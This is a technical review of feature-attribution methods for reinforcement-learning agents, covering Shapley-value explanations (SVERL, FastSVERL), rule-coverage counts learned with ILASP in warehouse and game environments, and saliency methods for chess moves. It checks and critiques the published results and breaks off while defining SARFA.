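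This value is the average probability of action a over all visited states that match s on the features in C, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. If C is empty, every visited state matches, so the average is p(a), the overall frequency of the action.

They considered two other definitions. The first trains a new agent on the reduced inputs, but that agent would solve a different problem and might behave nothing like the original. The second feeds the network a placeholder for each missing value, but the network was never trained to interpret the placeholder. The average needs no retraining, and they prove that, of all policies that use only the features in C, it is the closest to the original policy in mean squared error. It is still an assumption about how the agent would act without the other features, because the real agent always receives every feature.

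### A car at two junctions

The main example is an autonomous car that follows road signs, each showing an arrow and the distance to the destination. At the first junction the sign reads (R, 10), meaning right and 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second it reads (L, 2), and the car turns left and arrives. Each junction accounts for half of the visited states. Either the arrow or the distance alone is enough to identify the junction.

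| State | Action | Neither known | Direction only | Distance only | Both | Value of direction | Value of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (R, 10) | right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| (R, 10) | left | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| (L, 2) | right | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| (L, 2) | left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, adding direction first raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. Adding it after distance changes nothing, because the probability is already 1. Direction's Shapley value is the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25, and the same reasoning gives 0.25 for distance.

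SVERL's second game attributes the outcome, the expected return from a state, to the features. The car acts on partial information whenever it is in that state and sees everything elsewhere. Each move gives a reward of −1 and arriving adds 10, so the return from the first junction is 8. Turning left there leads to an equally long route, so the return is 8 whichever features the car knows, and both features get zero. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the journey with a return of −1, while the correct turn gives 9. A car that knows neither feature turns each way half the time and has an expected return of 4. Knowing either feature raises this to 9, so each gets 2.5.

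The third game attributes a prediction of the return. An observer who knows neither feature predicts 8.5, the average over the two junctions. At the first junction, learning either feature lowers the prediction to 8, so each feature gets a Shapley value of −0.25. Across the three games, the arrow in state (R, 10) therefore contributes +0.25 to the probability of turning right, 0 to the return and −0.25 to the predicted return.

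### A blank noughts-and-crosses board

Outcome and prediction differ more sharply in Tic-Tac-Toe. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent that plays X perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw, worth 0. In one position, the opponent threatens to complete a line and the agent must block it at the bottom centre. In the outcome game, the opponent's two squares get the highest values, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block and lose. In the prediction game, all nine squares get exactly zero, because every state leads to a draw and so no square helps predict the result.

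Applying SHAP to V(s) means using the prediction game, and on this board it would suggest that no feature matters. Shapley values can also make a feature seem to matter when it doesn't. In one small grid from the 2023 paper, the best action is north in every cell, so neither coordinate affects the agent's behaviour or its return. Shapley values for the action value of going north still give the vertical coordinate −0.5 in the first cell, because it shows that the goal is further away than average.

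Explaining only the probability of the best action can also mislead. In one state of another grid from that paper, the horizontal coordinate adds more than the vertical one to the probability of the best action, yet the two contribute equally to the return. The horizontal coordinate also raises the probability of the worst action, which the values for the best action alone don't show.

### Why signed values cancel

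Suppose an analyst wants a global score and averages a feature's signed values for action a over the visit distribution. The weights in the Shapley formula are the same in every state, so each bracket can be averaged separately. A bracket is the difference between two characteristic values, and the average of either one is

$$\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C]\,\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[\pi(S,a)] = p(a)$$

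The middle step uses the law of total expectation, by which the average of group averages, weighted by group size, equals the overall average. The result does not depend on C. Every bracket therefore averages to p(a) − p(a) = 0, so the feature's Shapley value also averages to zero.

In the road-sign table, the Shapley value of direction for turning right is +0.25 at one junction and −0.25 at the other. Each junction has weight 0.5, so the average is zero. The averages for distance and for turning left are also zero.

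Beechey and colleagues trace this result to the efficiency axiom, but efficiency shows only that the features' averages sum to zero, which would allow one feature to average +0.1 and another −0.1. Each feature's average is zero because each bracket is zero, so the same result would hold with coalition weights other than Shapley's. The prediction values cancel for the same reason, and in the example they are −0.25 and +0.25.

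Values also cancel across the actions within a state, because the probabilities always add up to 1. At the first junction, direction gets +0.25 for right and −0.25 for left. Another example has four actions. An agent moves clockwise around a grid of two cells by two, and observes each cell's number and colour. Cells 3 and 4 are both green, and the agent goes north from cell 3 and west from cell 4. In cell 3, the values are:

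| Feature | North | East | South | West | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | +0.625 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Colour | +0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | +0.125 | 0 |

Green raises the probability of west, the wrong action here, as much as it raises the probability of north. Adding each feature's Shapley values across actions would give zero for both features and hide the difference between them.

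### Averages that keep the signal

The simplest remedy is to average only over states where the agent takes the action. The car turns right only at (R, 10), so direction's average for turning right is +0.25 again. In general, for a deterministic policy, efficiency implies that the features' values for a add up to 1 − p(a) in states where the policy takes a, and to −p(a) in all other states. These totals cancel when averaged over all states, but their average over the states where the agent takes a is 1 − p(a).

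Unlike the global permutation score, the sum of the Shapley values for an action does not shrink when the action is rare. For a robot that loads on 5% of its steps, the values add up to 0.95 in each loading state. They are still measured against all visited states, so "shelf in front" still receives credit.

A related method averages each feature's signed Shapley value for the action chosen in each state. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) does this for classifiers, using the label that actually occurred in place of the chosen action. These averages sum to the classifier's accuracy minus the accuracy it would have without any features, assuming it draws labels at random from its predicted probabilities. In the car example, knowing the sign raises accuracy to 1 from the 0.5 achieved by guessing turns according to their overall frequency. Each feature gets half of this improvement, or 0.25.

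For a robot that either moves (95% of steps) or loads (5%), the total is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. Loading accounts for half of this despite its rarity, because a rare action is harder to guess. Its share is much smaller if the analyst treats driving forward, turning left and turning right as separate actions. A feature can still lose credit if it points to the chosen action in some states and away from it in others.

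Most published global scores instead use mean absolute SHAP, which the original SHAP software also computes, according to *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024). By this measure, each feature of the road sign would get 0.25 for turning right.

A feature with a high mean absolute SHAP value may have no overall direction of effect. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) proves this with a model that depends linearly on one feature and on the square of another. The squared feature can have the higher mean absolute SHAP value even though its coefficient in the best linear fit is zero. For instance, if a robot slows down whenever it drifts from the middle of an aisle, its speed depends on its sideways position, but moving it further to the right does not make it slower on average.

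Squaring the values also prevents cancellation. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, found this problem when adding up explanations of single predictions, and avoided it by redefining the game with squared differences. *InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends using the variance of a feature's Shapley value across inputs to test whether the feature matters. When the signed values average to zero, this variance equals their mean square. In the paper's example, the term cos(2πx₁) is zero at x₁ = 0.25 but nonzero at most other points. Likewise, a Shapley value of zero in a single state is weak evidence that an agent ignores the feature.

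### Scores based on performance

Outcome values do not have to cancel, because the return of an agent that knows nothing is not an average over visited states. In the road-sign example they are 0 and 2.5 for each feature, which average to 1.25. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues built two explanations of performance on this. The local version is the outcome game, which removes features in one state only. The global version removes them in every state:

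$$\Phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[\phi_i(v^{\text{global}}, s)\bigr], \qquad v^{\text{global}}(C) = \text{expected return from } s \text{ if the policy sees only } C \text{ everywhere}$$

They intended the global figure to help a planner decide which part of the road system to improve. Seeing a pedestrian matters a great deal to a car in a few states, while road markings help it in many.

The test grid has two columns. The agent starts at the bottom of the left column (state 1) or the right column (state 2). A wall blocks the way north from state 1, so the agent has to go east to state 2 and then north through states 3 and 4 to the goal. The reward is −1 for each move and +10 for reaching the goal. The features are the coordinates x and y. In state 1, the local values are 4 for x and 2 for y. In state 2, they are +0.33 for x and −0.17 for y. States 1 and 2 are in the same row, so an agent that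 knows only y is more likely to go east in state 2, which wastes a move.

The published global values, 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y, seem to contain a mistake. The agent visits state 1 half as often as each of the other three states, and with those frequencies the definitions give 0.86 for x and 0.36 for y. Swapping the frequencies of states 1 and 2 gives exactly the published values. x ranks first in both cases.

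The global score for y is positive, so it doesn't show the harm that y does in state 2. This is partly because gains in other states offset that harm even before the scores are averaged over states. Starting from state 2, an agent that knows only y loses a third of a move there but saves a sixth of a move in each of states 3 and 4. The expected return is therefore 6.5 with or without y, and y's global value for state 2 is exactly zero. The global score also doesn't show whether x matters for going east or for going north, and it leaves out any influence that doesn't change the return, such as the arrow's at the first junction.

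*BXRL* (2026) adds that a feature central to how the environment works can still score zero if knowing it would not improve the agent's decisions. It also notes that the 2023 paper tested only small problems with exact solutions, and no neural-network policies.

People can misinterpret even exact Shapley values. In its taxi example, the 2023 paper accidentally swapped the values for the taxi's x and y coordinates, then argued at some length that y should matter more because without it the taxi might try to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. The argument was plausible despite the swap, so plausibility seems to be weak evidence that a Shapley value is right. The 2025 paper corrects the mistake and attributes the faulty explanation to looking at only some of the coalitions.

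### Unknown features: conditional or marginal

All the values so far use a conditional characteristic function, which fills in the missing features from states that match the known ones. A marginal characteristic function keeps the known features and takes the rest from any visited state, whether or not the combination makes sense:

$$\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\pi(s_C, S_{\bar{C}}, a)\,]$$

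Here C̄ is the set of features outside C. The SHAP package works this way, as did the earlier reinforcement-learning studies that relied on it. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) also describes a baseline version, which takes every missing value from one fixed reference input.

The choice can change which features get credit. Suppose the car's network reads only the arrow. In the marginal version, knowing the distance leaves the probability of turning right at 0.5, so direction gets +0.5 and distance gets 0. For a second car whose network reads only the distance, these values are swapped. The two cars behave identically on the road, and the conditional version gives both features 0.25 for either car. But if a vandal reversed the arrow on the first sign, only the first car would turn the wrong way. Conditional values cannot show this difference, which a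 safety engineer would want to know about.

The marginal version finds the difference by querying the policy on signs such as (R, 2), which the car never encounters. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version because it avoids such impossible states. They also argue that networks use almost every input to some degree, so an unused feature with a value of exactly zero is rare in practice. This second argument is weak, because the engineer would learn nearly as much from a value close to zero.

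Mase and colleagues describe a case where the conditional version is clearly better. A lender's model may have no access to a protected attribute such as ethnicity and still discriminate through features that correlate with it. Marginal values for the attribute are always zero, because they only measure the effect of inputs the model uses. Conditional values also reflect information correlated with those inputs, so they can be non-zero even for a variable that was absent from the training data, and an auditor can use them to look for indirect discrimination. Mase and colleagues still expect analysts to need more than one method.

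Newer work uses both definitions. Qian and colleagues adopt the conditional one. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) can use either and applies it to the value function, so its attributions belong to the prediction game.

The cancellation also occurs with marginal values. Let g(C) be the average probability of action a when the features in C come from one randomly chosen visited state and the rest come from another. Swapping the two states does not change the average, so g(C) = g(C̄). Averaged over states, the bracket for coalition C is g(C ∪ {i}) − g(C). The bracket for the coalition of all features outside C ∪ {i} is the negative of this and has the same Shapley weight, so the brackets cancel in pairs. This requires the replacement values to come from the same set of states that is averaged over. If they come from other states, such as those visited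 earlier in training, the signed average can differ from zero, but it then partly reflects the difference between the two sets of states.

### What the calculation costs

With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, so each extra feature doubles the number, and each characteristic value is an average over the state space. Beechey and colleagues came close to the limit of exact calculation with a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, which has 16 features and about 175,000 states. One explanation of that game requires 65,536 coalitions and up to about 11 billion terms.

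Explaining every action instead of one takes little extra computation, because a policy network outputs the probabilities of all the actions at once. The queries that give the averages for loading also give them for driving and turning, and only the final arithmetic grows with the number of actions. Saving computation is therefore a poor reason to publish one combined score instead of one per action. Explaining outcomes takes much more computation, because each pair of a state and a coalition defines a slightly different policy whose return has to be estimated.

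*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* replaces the exact calculation with trained networks, in a method called FastSVERL. For behaviour, it works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the policy's action probabilities from states in which a value that never occurs replaces some of the features. Many states look the same after this masking, so the best the network can do is predict their average, which is the conditional characteristic value.
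2. Train another network to output one number per feature for any state and action. For randomly chosen coalitions, the numbers of the members should add up to the change in probability that the coalition causes. The method samples coalitions with weights that make the Shapley values the best possible solution.
3. Divide any remaining discrepancy equally among the features, so that efficiency holds exactly.

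After training, explaining a new state takes a single pass through the second network.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the accuracy on small versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind, where exact values are available. In the smallest version, with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour characteristic, the outcome characteristic and the outcome Shapley values. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is small for a return that counts whole guesses but would be large for a contribution of 0.25 to a probability. Errors in the first network also carried over into the second.

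They then measured how training time grows, using grids with different numbers of dimensions. The number of training updates needed rose roughly polynomially with the number of states. For a fixed number of states, adding features made little difference, so the computation no longer grew exponentially with the number of features. In larger versions of Mastermind, with 24, 30 and 36 features, the first network needed between 1.1 and 1.3 million updates and the second between 0.7 and 0.8 million. These numbers hardly changed as the number of states grew from at least 43 million to at least 280 billion.

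These large tests show that training converges, but not that the results are accurate. Exact values are infeasible to compute at that size, and the second network can only learn to explain whatever the first one produces. In one position the researchers examined, the method gave the most credit to recent guesses whose clues were enough to deduce the code, and almost none to the empty rows. This looks sensible, but it is a single example.

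A variant leaves out the first network. Each time it needs a characteristic value, it picks one visited state that matches the known features and uses the policy's probability in that state. Single samples are noisy, but the noise averages out during training. In the small game, this variant halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training on exact characteristic values. It saved little time for outcome explanations, where estimating returns takes most of the time.

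FastSVERL can also update its explanations while an agent is still learning. With one or two updates to the explanation network for each policy update, errors rose sharply whenever the policy changed quickly, but with 10 or 50 they stayed fairly low. Reusing data from earlier in training was less accurate than collecting new data, even after reweighting the old data to resemble the current policy's choices. Continuous states are harder to handle because the method depends on knowing which states the agent visits, and recorded experience covers them sparsely.

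When a problem is too large for exact values, an analyst can partly check an approximation by testing whether its values cancel over states and over actions, which takes almost no computation. A network that fails either test has made errors, but one that passes both may still have divided the credit wrongly among the features.

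## Experiments that count features in learned rules, action by action

Veronese and colleagues fit logical rules to a log of what trained agents did, then count how often each feature appears in the rules for each action. Shapley values, by contrast, are computed by querying the policy. The paper's main contribution is a set of measures, including these counts, for studying how agents train, coordinate and cope with new settings. From the counts, the researchers report, for example, that the position of wanted shelves matters much more for loading than its average over the whole policy suggests. This comes close to testing, on trained agents, whether a whole-policy score understates the importance of a feature that decides one action.

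### From a log to a set of rules

The method has four steps:

1. Run the trained agents and record each state together with the action taken in it.
2. Translate each state into predicates, which are statements that a logic program can process. For the warehouse, the researchers defined four: *ego* for what the robot carries, and *good_shelf*, *goal* and *agent* for the direction and distance of a wanted shelf, a goal cell and the other robot.
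3. Pass the translated record to ILASP, a program that searches for the shortest set of rules that fits a set of examples. Each example holds the predicates for one state, the action that the rules should produce there, and the other actions, which they should not produce.
4. Measure how well the rules match the log and how often each predicate appears in them.

A rule consists of an action and a list of conditions. The rule for turning right mentioned earlier reads

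`right :- ego(g), goal(east, V1), V1 >= 1`

where *g* stands for a wanted ("good") shelf and V1 is the distance to the goal cell.

The preference for short rules affects what they leave out. Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, explain that when examples may contain errors, each one carries a penalty for failing to fit it. ILASP then minimises

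$$|H| + \sum_{e \text{ not covered}} \text{penalty}(e)$$

where |H| is the length of the rule set H. If every penalty is 1, a rule of length four is worth adding only if it lets the program fit more than four additional examples. Behaviour that takes many conditions to describe, or that seldom occurs, may therefore get no rule at all.

### Activation rate and feature coverage

The activation rate of an action is the share of the occasions on which the agent took it where the rules also produce it:

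$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\sum_t \mathbf{1}[\,a_t = a \text{ and } a \in H(s_t)\,]}{\sum_t \mathbf{1}[\,a_t = a\,]}$$

Here H(s) is the set of actions that the rules produce in state s. If a robot loads 40 times and a loading rule applies 30 of those times, the activation rate for loading is 0.75.

Feature coverage is the share of the rules' conditions that mention a given feature:

$$\phi(f) = \frac{\sum_k n_k(f)}{\sum_k |B_k|}$$

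B_k is the list of conditions in rule k, and n_k(f) is the number of those conditions that include feature f. Summing over the loading rules alone gives the feature's coverage for loading, a per-action summary.

### Three kinds of agent

The result about loading comes from the two warehouse robots. Each robot sees only the cells within three steps of its own, and an episode lasts 100 time steps. Veronese and colleagues trained the pair for 30 million steps with MAPPO, an algorithm for training several agents at once. They extracted rules at training checkpoints and repeated the process with 10 random seeds.

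Simple Adversary, a game run with five seeds, provides a contrast. Two defenders try to stay close to one of two landmarks, the goal, while keeping an adversary away from it. Only the defenders know which landmark is the goal. Each agent moves up, down, left or right, and the predicates give the direction and distance of both landmarks and of the other two agents.

The running example is a car crossing a road junction among other vehicles. It can slow down, speed up or hold its speed (called "idle"). It receives a penalty of 5 for a collision and rewards for arriving and for driving fast. The predicates indicate whether other vehicles are near, far, directly ahead, in the same lane or crossing, and whether the car itself is crossing.

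### What the counts showed

In the warehouse, *ego* had high coverage throughout training. Among the other predicates, *good_shelf* and *goal* appeared most often. Coverage of *good_shelf* grew as the robots learned, while coverage of *goal* fell from 25% to 20%. *Good_shelf* stood out far more in the rules for loading than it did on average across the policy. Veronese and colleagues show these results as curves averaged over both robots.

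The average did not hide the feature, though. An auditor who saw only the policy-wide curves would still find *good_shelf* near the top.

The rarity of loading can't explain the gap either, because coverage ignores how often the agent takes each action. The weighted mean derived earlier for permutation scores does count each action in proportion to its frequency. If an analyst pools all the rules, each action counts in proportion to the number of conditions in its rules. If the analyst averages the scores of the four actions, each counts for a quarter. A feature with 60% coverage for loading would then average at least 15%, even if the robot loaded on one step in a thousand. The experiment therefore shows that loading and moving draw on different features, which is necessary but not sufficient for a frequency-weighted score to mislead.

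In Simple Adversary, coverage was higher for *agent_0* than for the other features, which all had about the same coverage. For a defender, *agent_0* is the adversary, and for the adversary it is one of the defenders. Veronese and colleagues conclude that the position of an opponent matters most in deciding how to protect or reach the goal. That explanation is incomplete, because the adversary's other predicate for agents, *agent_1*, also refers to an opponent.

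The similar scores of the remaining features may come partly from averaging over agents. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls the same game "physical deception" and counts the defenders as successful if they split up to cover all the targets. If one defender guards the goal and the other guards the decoy, each depends mainly on a different landmark, and averaging over the two defenders makes the landmarks look equally important.

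Veronese and colleagues found signs of such a division of labour. They measured the semantic distance between two sets of rules, which is 0 if both always produce the same actions and 1 if they never produce the same action. The distance between the two defenders' rules was nearly as large as the distance between a defender's rules and the adversary's.

### Counting by hand

The paper prints the ten rules learned for one robot in the best of the ten training runs. The table counts the predicates in these rules, except numeric comparisons such as "V1 >= 1".

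| Action | *ego* | *good_shelf* | *goal* | *agent* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Turn left | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Turn right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Load | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 10 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 24 |

In these rules, *good_shelf* accounts for 8 of 24 predicates overall and 2 of 6 for loading, which is one third in both cases. Its share is highest in the rules for turning left, at 4 of 8. Counting the numeric comparisons as conditions lowers the shares to 21% overall and 20% for loading, which are still nearly equal.

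Counting the four actions equally produces a small gap between the policy-wide figure for *good_shelf* (27%) and the figure for loading (33%). The published curve probably uses this kind of average, since its caption mentions averaging over actions. The same calculation gives 20% for *goal*, which matches the published figure at the end of training, while pooling the rules gives 12.5%. The match could be a coincidence because it comes from a single set of rules. Either way, the claim about loading is based on the average over training runs, and the printed example does not illustrate it.

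The *ego* column shows that coverage depends on the length of the rules. Each rule mentions *ego* exactly once, so the coverage of *ego* is 1 divided by the average number of predicates per rule. It is 50% for turning right and 33% for loading only because the loading rules are longer. What the robot carries is hardly less important for loading than for turning right, since it determines whether loading picks up a shelf or sets one down.

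The printed rules for the adversary don't show the published pattern either. Of their eight predicates, four refer to *landmark_0*, two to *landmark_1* and one to each of the other agents. The feature with the highest average coverage in this game, *agent_0*, appears in only one of them.

### How much behaviour the rules reproduce

The activation rate of the whole warehouse rule set rose from about 8% at the start of training to almost 30% at the end. Even at the end, the rules failed to produce the robot's action on more than two thirds of the steps, so the count may miss features that drive those steps. Although ILASP's formal goal in this study was to fit every example, it presumably left most of them unfitted to keep the rule set short.

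Even 30% may be an overestimate, because the activation rate does not penalise rules for producing too many actions. Suppose a robot that carries nothing has one wanted shelf a cell to the north and another two cells to the south. Two printed rules then apply, one for driving forward and one for turning left, and either action counts as a match. Four rules with no conditions, one for each action, would score 100%.

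The single rule "always drive forward" would match every forward step. If the robots drive forward on more than 30% of their steps, as seems likely in a warehouse, that rule would reproduce more of their behaviour than the learned rules do. This comparison assumes that the learned rules' total is an average weighted by how often the robots take each action. The paper instead describes it as the sum of the four actions' rates, in which case the average rate per action would be below 8%.

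The total combines actions with very different results. The activation rate for loading rose considerably during training, while the rates for driving and turning hardly changed. The finding about *good_shelf* is therefore based on comparing a fairly well-supported count for loading with a policy-wide average that comes mostly from poorly fitting rules.

Veronese and colleagues attribute the difference to robots being able to substitute one movement for another. Three left turns have the same result as one right turn, and a robot that needs to face the other way can turn twice in either direction. In ILASP's examples, the alternative counts as a mistake, even when it is just as good. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) avoids this problem with a method that can map one state to several equally good actions. In Simple Adversary,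 where an agent moves in the chosen direction without turning first, the rules matched movements much better.

Missing information may be another cause. None of the four warehouse predicates records which way the robot is facing. The printed rules make most sense if "north" means straight ahead. If it means a compass direction, the rules don't specify whether driving forward takes the robot towards a shelf or away from it.

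The rules can also miss an action that becomes rare. In Simple Adversary, the activation rates for the adversary's moves up and down fell to zero during training. The researchers explain that the two landmarks are often almost level with each other, so the adversary learned to move mainly sideways. The adversary's printed rules still include one for each vertical move. These two rules contain five of the eight predicates, including both that refer to other agents. Coverage counts these predicates in full, even though such rules had stopped matching what the adversary did.

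### Why a count is not an effect

A rule can fit the log by coincidence. A robot carrying a wanted shelf needs to reach a goal cell, but neither of the printed rules for driving forward with such a shelf includes a condition about the goal. One requires another wanted shelf at least three cells to the east, and the other requires the second robot to be somewhere to the east. These conditions look like accidents of the recorded episodes, but they count toward coverage in the same way as the condition that a shelf is within reach when the robot loads.

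A feature's coverage can also change while the agent's behaviour stays the same. In *Online inductive learning from answer sets for efficient reinforcement learning exploration*, Veronese, Meli and Farinelli (2025) applied a similar method to Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects food and avoids ghosts. On the larger of two maps, one training run kept alternating between two sets of rules that differed only in one rule about nearby food. The researchers considered this rule largely redundant because another rule covered much the same situations. Food accounts for 2 of 5 predicates (40%) with the extra rule and 1 of 4 (25%) without it.

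On the smaller map, the final rules were to move towards adjacent food and towards adjacent power capsules, which let Pac-Man eat ghosts. Ghosts do not appear in the rules, so their coverage is zero, even though Pac-Man loses 500 points and the game ends if a ghost catches him. The rules came only from the best-scoring episodes, in which Pac-Man may have had few narrow escapes. The researchers also left the action "stop" out of the learning task because the agent rarely used it. An analyst who relied on these rules would not learn when the agent stops and might wrongly conclude that it ignores ghosts.

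The scrambling test mentioned earlier, which Veronese and colleagues call constant permutation, randomly changes the values inside one predicate, for example from "carries a wanted shelf" to "carries an unwanted shelf", and measures how much the activation rate falls. Scrambling *ego* or *good_shelf* reduced the rate far more than scrambling the other two predicates. In Simple Adversary, scrambling any one predicate had a smaller effect, which they take as confirmation that the features are about equally important there.

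Unlike coverage, this test accounts for how often each rule applies. However, it scrambles the inputs to the rules rather than to the neural network, so it cannot show that the network depends on the same features. The form of the rules also partly determines the outcome. In the printed set, *ego* appears in all ten rules, *good_shelf* in five, and *goal* and *agent* in three each. Two of the three rules with *agent* accept any distance to the other robot, so changing that distance has no effect on them. Finally, the published comparison uses the activation rate of the whole rule set, so it does not test the claim about loading.

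### Rules in other warehouses

A rule that captures a real skill should also fit behaviour in settings where ILASP did not learn it. Veronese and colleagues calculated the activation rates of the final rules from the original warehouse on logs from three harder versions. The first had one wanted shelf at a time instead of two, the second had a grid of 20 by 10 cells with 80 shelves, and the third combined both changes.

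The activation rate fell for every action, especially in the larger warehouses, but stayed fairly high for loading. The researchers suggest that the loading rules are the best candidates for reuse. When they placed the landmarks in Simple Adversary closer together or further apart, the rates changed less than in the warehouse.

The loading result is useful but unsurprising. A robot can only pick up a shelf it has reached, so any competent robot will load in much the same situation in any warehouse. The loading rules may transfer well because they describe how the warehouse works. How a robot drives to a shelf depends more on the layout and on what it has learned.

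### Checking rules against the network

Veronese and colleagues present feature coverage as an improvement on standard importance methods, which they say treat the policy network as a single unit. But they did not calculate SHAP or permutation scores for their networks. Their importance measure for the entire policy is also coverage, averaged over actions. The experiment therefore cannot show that a standard score would have missed the role of *good_shelf* in loading. Standard methods can also work one action at a time, as SVERL does with Shapley values.

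Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, combine learned rules with feature-importance scores from the agent's network. They run LIME on a sample of decisions and add up each feature's importance for taking or avoiding each action. When their program builds a rule, it favours conditions that separate the examples well and use features with high importance for that action. They also learn negative rules, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". These rules capture features that prevent an action, which counting features only in rules for the actions taken could miss.

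Tappler and colleagues keep only rules that are at least 90% accurate on separate data and apply in at least 1% of cases, rather than describing the whole policy. Their experiments included six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. On the intersection task, which comes from the same simulator that Veronese and colleagues used, an average of only about 21 rules per policy passed, compared with between 85 and 122 on the Pac-Man levels. Short, accurate rules therefore seem hard to find for this task.

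The 1% minimum excludes rare actions. A rule that is 90% accurate and applies in 1% of cases is right in 0.9% of all cases, so no rule can recommend an action that the agent takes less often than that. The car from the earlier example, which brakes hard on one step in ten thousand, would have no rule for hard braking.

Adding up LIME scores for each action in the warehouse would directly test the claim about *good_shelf*. If *good_shelf* had a much higher share of the total importance for loading than for the other actions, the contrast would exist in the network as well as in the rules. LIME also has weaknesses, as the R-LOCO tests showed, but its errors would not depend on how ILASP worded the rules.

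### One action, several decisions

Separating the rules by action does not always separate the agent's decisions. The loading action, for example, both picks shelves up and sets them down. A robot has to set one shelf down before it can pick up another, so about half of all successful loading actions are unloading. Veronese and colleagues, however, attribute the good fit of the loading rules to loading having "a unique and unambiguous outcome".

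The two printed rules for loading reflect this. One applies when the robot carries nothing and a wanted shelf is at distance zero. The other applies when it carries an unwanted shelf, a goal cell lies to the west and the other robot is at most one cell away in the same direction. Counting them separately gives:

| Decision | *ego* | *good_shelf* | *goal* | *agent* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a shelf | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
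| Set a shelf down | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*good_shelf* makes up two thirds of the predicates for picking up a shelf, twice its share of the whole rule set, and none of those for setting one down. Counting by decision therefore shows the contrast that counting by action did not, although three predicates per decision are not much evidence.

The rule for setting a shelf down is also very narrow. A robot returning a shelf after a delivery needs an empty place to leave it, but no predicate describes empty places. ILASP used the positions of the goal and the other robot instead, which probably match only a few of the set-downs in the log. If so, the activation rate for loading cannot be much above 50% for this robot, even if the rules capture every pick-up.

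Plain coverage can understate a feature's importance as well as overstate it, because it ignores how often each rule applies. If the pick-up rule accounted for 90% of the matches for loading, weighting rules by their matches would raise the coverage of *good_shelf* for that action from 33% to 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 0 = 60%.

The count also depends on how people define the predicates. The pick-up rule requires a wanted shelf to be at distance zero to the east and at distance zero to the south, which most naturally describes one shelf in the robot's own cell. A designer could replace the two conditions with a single predicate, "wanted shelf here". The robot would behave the same, but the share of shelf predicates in the loading rules would fall from 2 of 6 to 1 of 5.

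At the road junction, "idle" also covers several decisions. Its activation rate was lower than those for slowing down and speeding up. Veronese and colleagues point out that a car may hold a low speed or a high speed, which are quite different situations. Their predicates cannot distinguish these situations because they describe positions, not speed, even though the car's network receives the velocity of every vehicle. The distance to other vehicles and whether they were crossing had the highest coverage, while being in the same lane or directly ahead seemed almost unnecessary. This ranking could not include speed, however much the car depended on it.

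Software could help choose predicates. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) proposes generating them automatically, as part of a system that uses a language model to write explanations and then turns these into rules. Whether people or software choose the predicates, an analyst can look for omissions by listing the network's inputs and checking that each one affects at least one predicate. At the junction, this check would have shown that speed was missing.

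## Experiments with saliency maps for single moves in games

The rule counts of Veronese and colleagues were separate for each action but averaged over states. A saliency map for a game covers a single frame or board position, so researchers can hold the state fixed and compare scores that combine changes in all the actions with scores that follow only the action the agent took. Chess suits this comparison because a position usually offers dozens of legal moves, and strong players can identify the pieces that make a particular move work.

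### From the whole policy to one move

Besides the score described earlier, which covers all the actions, Greydanus and colleagues defined one for the value function:

$$S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(V(I) - V(I')\bigr)^2$$

In their agents, the regions that most affected the policy were generally very different from those that most affected the value. Neither score is specific to the action the agent then took.

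Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, followed the chosen action instead. Their program finds the objects on a game screen by comparing it with stored pictures, paints over one object in the background colour, and records how far the action value falls:

$$w = Q(s, \hat{a}) - Q(s_o, \hat{a})$$

Here â is the chosen action and s_o is the state without the object. The result is positive if the object raises the expected return and negative if it lowers it. But an action value also reflects how good the state is, so an object that makes every move better also gets a high score.

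Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to correct this. They wanted a feature to score highly only if removing it hurts the chosen action more than the alternatives, and does so without mainly rearranging the alternatives. The calculation starts by removing a feature, such as a chess piece, to turn state s into s′. It then converts the action values into shares that add up to 1 and records how much the chosen action's share drops:

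$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

Next it leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the remaining actions among themselves (P_rem), and measures how much these change. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical:

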